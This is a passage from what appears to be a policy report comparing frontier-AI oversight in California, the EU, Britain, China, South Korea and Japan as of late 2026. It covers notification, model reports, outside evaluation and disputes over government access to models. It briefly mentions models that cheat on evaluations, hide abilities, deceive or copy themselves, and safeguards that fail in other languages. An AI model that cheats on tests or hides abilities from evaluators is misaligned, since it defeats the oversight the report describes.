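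The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 might still matter to the case, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. But the choice suggests that the state's general laws gave Bonta a more useful basis for suing over this attack than the law written for frontier AI. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known as of early December.

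### The Carnegie report and the next steps

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, examines how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. It presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting for evidence leaves people unprotected. The law is supposed to produce that evidence by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

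Singer and colleagues conclude that SB 53 is a critical first step and that more should follow. They want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices the state still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

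Verification is the weakest part of the design so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and would leave enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year largely supports this objection. The Hugging Face investigation began after OpenAI's own disclosure, and critics had to find the alleged GPT-5.3-Codex breach themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is plausible, but a state learns much less from companies' disclosures if nobody checks them.

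The Carnegie study also illustrates how few people do this work. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which files them. A member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further California laws that begin to set up a system for outside checks but do not yet require any. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and the state must set the approval criteria by May 1, 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit under this law as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and to follow independence standards, but it does not require developers to hire them.

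On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend policies by November 16 on mandatory verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so even a bill that passed quickly in 2027 would probably not bind developers until 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin.

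## European Union: notification, model reports and outside evaluators

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires developers to tell a public authority about a powerful new model, usually before releasing it and sometimes before it has finished training. No American law requires this. The requirement covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the developers of these models through its AI Office.

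Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on dangerous models. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Other developers have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the package postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on time. The amended Act keeps the two-week deadline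 for notices and the Commission's power to evaluate models.

### The two-week notice

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros. The threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so it probably covers more Claude models, including some that took fewer than 10^26 operations.

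The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Training on ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would cross the threshold in less than 12 days, but developers reserve chips well in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, gives this planning as a reason for early notice.

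The notice can therefore arrive months before a release, but it only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission might know that a model is coming without knowing whether it can help someone make a weapon.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used its computing power inefficiently might show that its model is far behind the frontier. The developer has to prove its case, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

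The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's benchmark results and its number of business users. This power could cover efficient models that the threshold misses, if the Commission learns of them. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

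It is less clear whether a developer must give notice of a model it uses only internally. Springlex's *Annex XIII*, an online copy of part of the Act, has a definition of general-purpose models that excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that lets only its own staff use a stronger model might argue that this exclusion applies. The Commission could reply that notice can be due during training, when every model is still in development.

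### What the model report contains

A signatory must also send the AI Office a model report, which is much more detailed than the notice. Among other things, it must include:

- a description of the model, its uses inside and outside the company, and its system prompt;
- a justification for judging the risks acceptable, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the methods of elicitation and scoring;
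- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards against misuse and theft;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none;
- the developer's general plans for improving the model over the next six months.

This would fill many of the gaps in system cards. If a developer reported that its model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the Office would also learn how the developer had run and scored the tests, and the samples would help the Office check that account. If the model had refused a third of the tasks, five random samples would include at least one refusal about 87% of the time. But if it had cheated on 5% of them, the samples would include no cheating 77% of the time, though the Office can ask for more.

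The last item gives the Office some warning of future models. So does the safety framework, in which the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached.

| What the AI Office gets | When it is due under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's approval, which must come within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release |
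| Model report | By release |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of the company's approval |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

The Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the model report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version that justifies the release, but the detailed test results could arrive three weeks after the public gets the model.

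The Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. This exception could matter for American developers if a model's results on the NSA's benchmarks are classified. A developer has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The Office can therefore read commercial information that is withheld from competitors, whereas Illinois's law gives officials a redacted audit report.

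A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and a serious incident or near miss. If the developer itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month.

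The Code's incident rule is also broader than California's. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, and the rule covers a model's whole life cycle. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, although California officials found that it did not meet their state's threshold.

### When outsiders must test a model

Signatories to the Code must test a model for each systemic risk and also have independent outside evaluators test it. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

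An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A strict reading would exclude a firm that needs the developer's fees to survive. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and the Code does not stop it from preferring a lenient one. The developer only has to explain in the model report how the evaluator's qualifications justified the choice.

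A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer must meet several conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

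The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. This requirement makes it harder for a developer to reach a large gain in ability through a series of small, untested steps.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 on biological weapons resembles the comparison this exception requires. OpenAI would have a weaker case for using the exception for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. The exception applies to each risk separately, so OpenAI could still have used it for another risk on which the two models were similar.

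The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The Code doesn't say how much extra caution makes up for the missing evaluation. The exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but a developer could offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the offers.

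### Adequate access, time and resources

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as the developer's own testing teams. The Code calls for "adequate" access, which can include the model's activations, gradients and written reasoning, as well as a version with the fewest safeguards. It also mentions the system prompt, relevant training data, past results, computing power and engineering help. Adequate access depends on the risk and the method, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels.

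The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough evaluation time for most risks and methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and METR had ten with Opus 5.5, but neither period alone proves a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum and a developer may rely on other evaluators to meet the requirement. The model report must describe the time and access each evaluator received, so the Office can check compliance.

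Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, the Code also requires its developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. This must include the model's most capable public version, with any readable reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not sue evaluators or close their accounts if they follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues wanted.

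### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that these powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request for information.

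For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Unlike the American states' fines, a fine near that size would exceed the $200 million that the developer in the earlier hypothetical saved by not waiting.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access.

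The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lets the Commission formally request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, up to everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluation, which would keep the test questions secret but could make a later leak harder to trace.

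The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but most experienced evaluators have worked with frontier developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experts with recent ties and experts with little experience.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Otherwise the EU has no waiting period, so a developer may release a model while officials are still reading the information about it. The early notice helps only if the Office uses the months before release to ask for test results and access.

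### Who has signed

The Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as of April 2026. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, having announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it believed the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

No major Chinese developer was on the list either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, compares eight developers' outside testing with the Code's standard in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Four of the eight had not signed the Code: Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

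### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative" but says the requests show that the Office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

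The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. No fine or formal model evaluation was publicly known as of early December.

The EU has had more difficulty getting access to Anthropic's most restricted models. Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, but EU officials were still asking for access in May. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

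In June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, and the two discussed how to make that access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The United States then imposed export controls. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the controls cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version.

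ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 and had already received GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and Techzine reported that ENISA's access did not include it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that nobody had explained which configuration ENISA was testing, or what would happen if the agency found a serious problem.

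The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new powers may have helped in the negotiations, but they have limits. A developer might keep a model out of Europe to avoid the Act, and Anthropic would still have to obey an American export order even if the EU fined it.

### Objections from both sides

Meta objects that the Code goes beyond the Act, but this matters less because the Code is voluntary and a developer may comply with the Act in another way. However, a company that refuses to sign faces more uncertainty because it has to persuade the Office that its own method is good enough. The Code's detail could become the expected standard even for companies that never agreed to it.

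Developers can also object that the threshold covers too many models, and the experts who wrote the safety chapter largely agree. They assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold or accept a developer's argument for an exception. If it raised the threshold, it would need to designate more models individually.

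Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported that Benifei wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. The Office could not yet enforce the rules in July. It now can, but it will still depend on developers to detect and report incidents.

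Safety advocates can also object that the Code leaves the main decisions to developers, which set their own risk thresholds, choose their evaluators and decide whether to release their models. The Code limits this freedom more than the American state laws do, because developers must justify their thresholds and allow a safety margin. But the justification helps only if officials have the time and skill to challenge it.

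Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a slightly higher official count from June, with more than 40 people in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the Office as a whole. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the unit and 200 for the Office. They also wanted the Commission to recruit as AISI does, by approaching experts directly, paying technical staff well above normal government rates and hiring them quickly.

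## United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, but no British law gives it a right of access to them. China requires companies to submit public AI services for testing before launch, though the tests mostly cover what a chatbot might say. South Korea and Japan have new AI laws, but neither law requires developers to notify the government before releasing a model.

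### What AISI offers developers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it has to be useful to developers.

Independent evaluation is useful partly because it finds flaws. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes a team that specialises in attacking AI systems and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave the team non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that British and American government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the companies' models and new techniques for attacking them.

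AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* pointed out in October 2024 that a government can also use secret information about real attackers to design its tests. Private evaluators rarely have such information. A developer's surprising claim is also more credible if a government body confirms it, as AISI did for Anthropic when it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI does not certify models as safe, and in 2024 it considered the science too immature to do so. Cooperation is therefore less risky for a developer, because AISI has no certificate to refuse. But it also means that a developer needs no official approval from AISI to release a model the institute has never seen.

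AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks and some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model | Several weeks |

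A worrying result in one tier was meant to trigger testing in the next, which works only if the developer hands over the model early enough. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November 2026. Under the 2024 plan, that would have been enough time for the light tier at most. AISI's methods have changed since that plan, and agents can now attempt a long hacking exercise in a day, but trials with human volunteers still take weeks.

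AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026, it and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Earlier that month, AISI had reported that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Early tests of closed American models can therefore give defenders advance warning of the hacking abilities that open-weight models will later have, though defenders now have less time to prepare.

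### Britain's promised law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, but no such law was in force by early December 2026.

The nearest measure is an amendment to another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a Telegraph report that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would tighten the bill's requirements for companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. A power company would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the amendment would not require the agent's developer to tell anyone about the model beforehand.

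The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, goes much further. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and it was due in Parliament on September 8. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the bill would ban anyone from building superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor and limit technology that might lead to it. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's support. This one would also do little about American developers that train their models in the United States.

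### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, so the restriction was not aimed only at Britain.

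The British government's first response was mild. As Jones reported, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not mention the missing model.

The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out what each side said:

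- A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official justified going first "because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.
- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model.
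- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to Bloomberg.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. No public account identifies a law behind it. The closest basis is Executive Order 14409. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. But the order's review is voluntary, and a company could have refused the request. Anthropic had good reason not to refuse, since the Commerce Department had forced it to switch off two models in June.

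The official's claim about a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. The claim could still be true if American officials had reviewed Astra first, which is possible because OpenAI had been talking to the administration about the model since August.

It is also uncertain how many models the companies held back from AISI. On September 22, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these releases and wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Mythos 5.1 is the only model they are known to have held back.

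| Model | Released | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, to selected organizations | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unconfirmed; press reports suggested not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, from November 10 to 13 |

There are reasonable security arguments for the American position. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous to share, and each additional organization that holds it is another target for thieves. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, American agencies would want to fix their own systems before anyone else learns of it.

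But AISI had been handling such models for years, and British and American agencies use much of the same software, so both would benefit if AISI found a flaw early. The two governments could also test at the same time, as their institutes did in late 2024 when they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Evaluators are already short of time, and taking turns leaves them with less. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned release, and the US government goes first and takes the full 30 days that the executive order allows. AISI would then have five days. It could run some automated tests but could not finish its own quality checks, and the developer would have almost no time to fix anything AISI found.

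### The reversal, and access by December

The request had been public for only a few weeks when the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed it after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher said the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this.

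The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. So the public evidence for the agreement came from a newspaper and the British government, and neither published any terms. It is unclear, for example, whether AISI may test at the same time as American agencies or only after them.

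Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He also said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

Later events support him on OpenAI. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its public release, and on December 1 it published its results for that model and GPT-6 Astra. It had tested both with their hacking safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI or Anthropic could settle the matter by stating when AISI received each new Claude model.

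A British law might not have prevented the dispute. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer a reason to resist an informal request from Washington. But an American company has to obey an export control, so it would have to keep the model out of Britain, and AISI still would not get access to it.

### China's security assessment

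China's rules come closest to requiring permission for a public launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, a category that covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

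The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. It then submits the results to the provincial office, which reviews them before the national regulator does. Officials can also question the model themselves. The procedure is formally a filing, but it works much like a license because a company cannot safely launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, explains what the company has to test. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, put similar requirements on a firmer footing in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must:

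- keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks;
- put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

Without the last requirement, a company could pass by making a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Staff must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

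The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes subversion and terrorism as well as political speech. None of the 31 concerns whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a network.

The document does tell companies to pay attention to those dangers, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no test or threshold for them. Even if a company added weapons questions, the 90% pass mark would be a poor safeguard. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 weapons questions in a test of 1,000 could still score 98%. The pass mark makes some sense for offensive remarks, which do limited harm one at a time, but a single useful answer about a weapon might be enough for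 an attacker.

The Measures also exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing anything. Hacking tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face would also be exempt.

### Chinese frameworks for severe risks

Chinese institutions have dealt with severe risks mainly through voluntary documents. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and to test their models by attacking them.

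In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary and resembles the safety frameworks of American developers. Its "red lines" mark dangers that a developer should not accept, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. That month the laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line.

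The national standards committee behind TC260-003 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, with guidance from the CAC. The non-binding framework covers the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It is a sign of what officials worry about, and the committee could later turn parts of it into required tests.

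China's main new statute is an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026. It commits the state to improving the monitoring and assessment of AI risks and to strengthening supervision. It gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules but does not create a test for dangerous abilities. Chinese officials already check models before launch through a filing system, so China could add such a test more easily than the United States could. It would still need experts who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability, which is much harder than grading answers to political questions.

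### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train and also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A presidential decree set the threshold and the conditions. A system must meet all of them, so the duties might not cover a very large but outdated model, and would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests that the duties would not apply to them either.

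The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require the operator to send them before release, wait for a reply or use an outside evaluator.

The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company that violates the safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys such an order. That fine would be 0.01% of the $200 million that the developer in the earlier hypothetical saved by not waiting, so the order is a much stronger tool than the fine.

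The government also announced that it would not impose fines during a grace period of at least one year, which could end as early as January 2027. It planned to limit investigations during that time to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea whom officials can question.

### Japan's law and its safety institute

Japan relies on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. The act created a headquarters for AI policy led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan and guidelines. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government measures. If someone's misuse of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice, but the act contains no fines and no compute threshold.

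A developer that ignored this advice might damage its reputation and its chances of government work. That may be an effective penalty for a Japanese company with many government customers, but it is likely to matter less to an American developer deciding whether to hold back a model worldwide.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, works inside a government technology agency. It has published voluntary guides on what to evaluate and how to attack a model's safeguards, covering ordinary business systems as well as frontier models. Like AISI, it has no legal right to an unreleased model. It has published far less than AISI about the hacking or weapons abilities of particular frontier models, so a Japanese bank that wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do would learn more from AISI's work.

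### Joint tests and the US-China channel

Japan and South Korea belong to the same international network of institutes as Britain and the United States, but China does not. The institutes first met as a network in November 2024, when AISI counted ten of them. The network later took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's joint tests mostly concern testing methods. One exercise, published in June 2025, compared safeguards across ten languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another. A second, published the following month, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Such exercises show whether two institutes would get the same result from the same model, which they need to know before relying on each other's work. The exercises do not give members a right to see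 a model, and they are not timed to a release.

Bilateral agreements go further. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The White House made its request in September 2026 despite that agreement. In the first half of 2026, AISI also made an agreement with Australia's institute on evaluation methods and issued a joint statement with Germany. These could spread expertise, but neither country is home to the developers whose models AISI most needs to see.

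Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards. But according to Butcher, Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an AI agent from one country attacked a network in the other, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, but the governments have not published a list of the incidents that either must report or a deadline for reporting them.

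Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other about a new model before its release. Such a promise would be hard to get because each side treats its best models as a military advantage. For part of September, the United States was unwilling to let even Britain test its models before release. Sharing information about incidents is an easier place to start, since the country that suffers an attack usually already knows something about it.

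## One model release under each set of rules

An American company with $6 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at hacking. This invented example takes place in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will be in force, and assumes that Congress has passed nothing new. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has never trained a larger model. Its schedule is:

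- January 4: it reserves 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.
- February 1 to March 19: it trains the model.
- April 1: its employees start using the model.
- June 1: selected partners get the model.
- July 1: the company sells access worldwide.

### Who hears about the model, and who could stop it

The European Commission gets the first notice. The company knows on January 4 that training will pass 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission by January 18, more than five months before the public release. It can't report the hacking ability then, because the model doesn't exist yet. It gives the AI Office the test results in the model report, which is due by release. If one of the June partners is in Europe, the Office might treat June 1 as the release date. The company must also arrange outside testing, unless an exception applies.

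The maximum EU fine, 3% of revenue, would be $180 million. That is slightly less than the $200 million that the developer in the earlier hypothetical saved by not waiting, so the threat of a fine might not make this company delay.

California, New York and Illinois receive no notification, because training the model took only 40% of the computing needed for their laws to apply. This would be true even if the company also had a larger model. According to the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework applies to its "frontier models", and this model would still not be one.

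Under the US federal rules, the model's hacking ability matters more than its size. If the company volunteers for review under Executive Order 14409 and the model counts as covered, the government could have access from May 2, 30 days before the partners do. The order also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs, so work on fixing the flaws the model finds could start before July. If the company declines review, it doesn't have to tell federal officials anything. CAISI and Britain's AISI can test the model before release only if the company lets them.

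South Korea's threshold is also too high to cover the model, and Japan requires no notice. The company must file a security assessment before offering the model to the public in mainland China.

The US Commerce Department could act fastest to stop the release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 with an "is informed" letter, which required a license before any foreign person could use them. The letter set no compute threshold, so a similar one could cover this model.

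The legal basis is uncertain, however. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. If courts decided it does not, the department might still be able to stop the company from sending the weights overseas, but not from selling access through American servers. The directive lasted only 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so there was little time to test the question in court.

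*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That seems too strong given the June letter, at least for foreign users. But CSIS is right that no American law was written to compel a developer to withhold a model.

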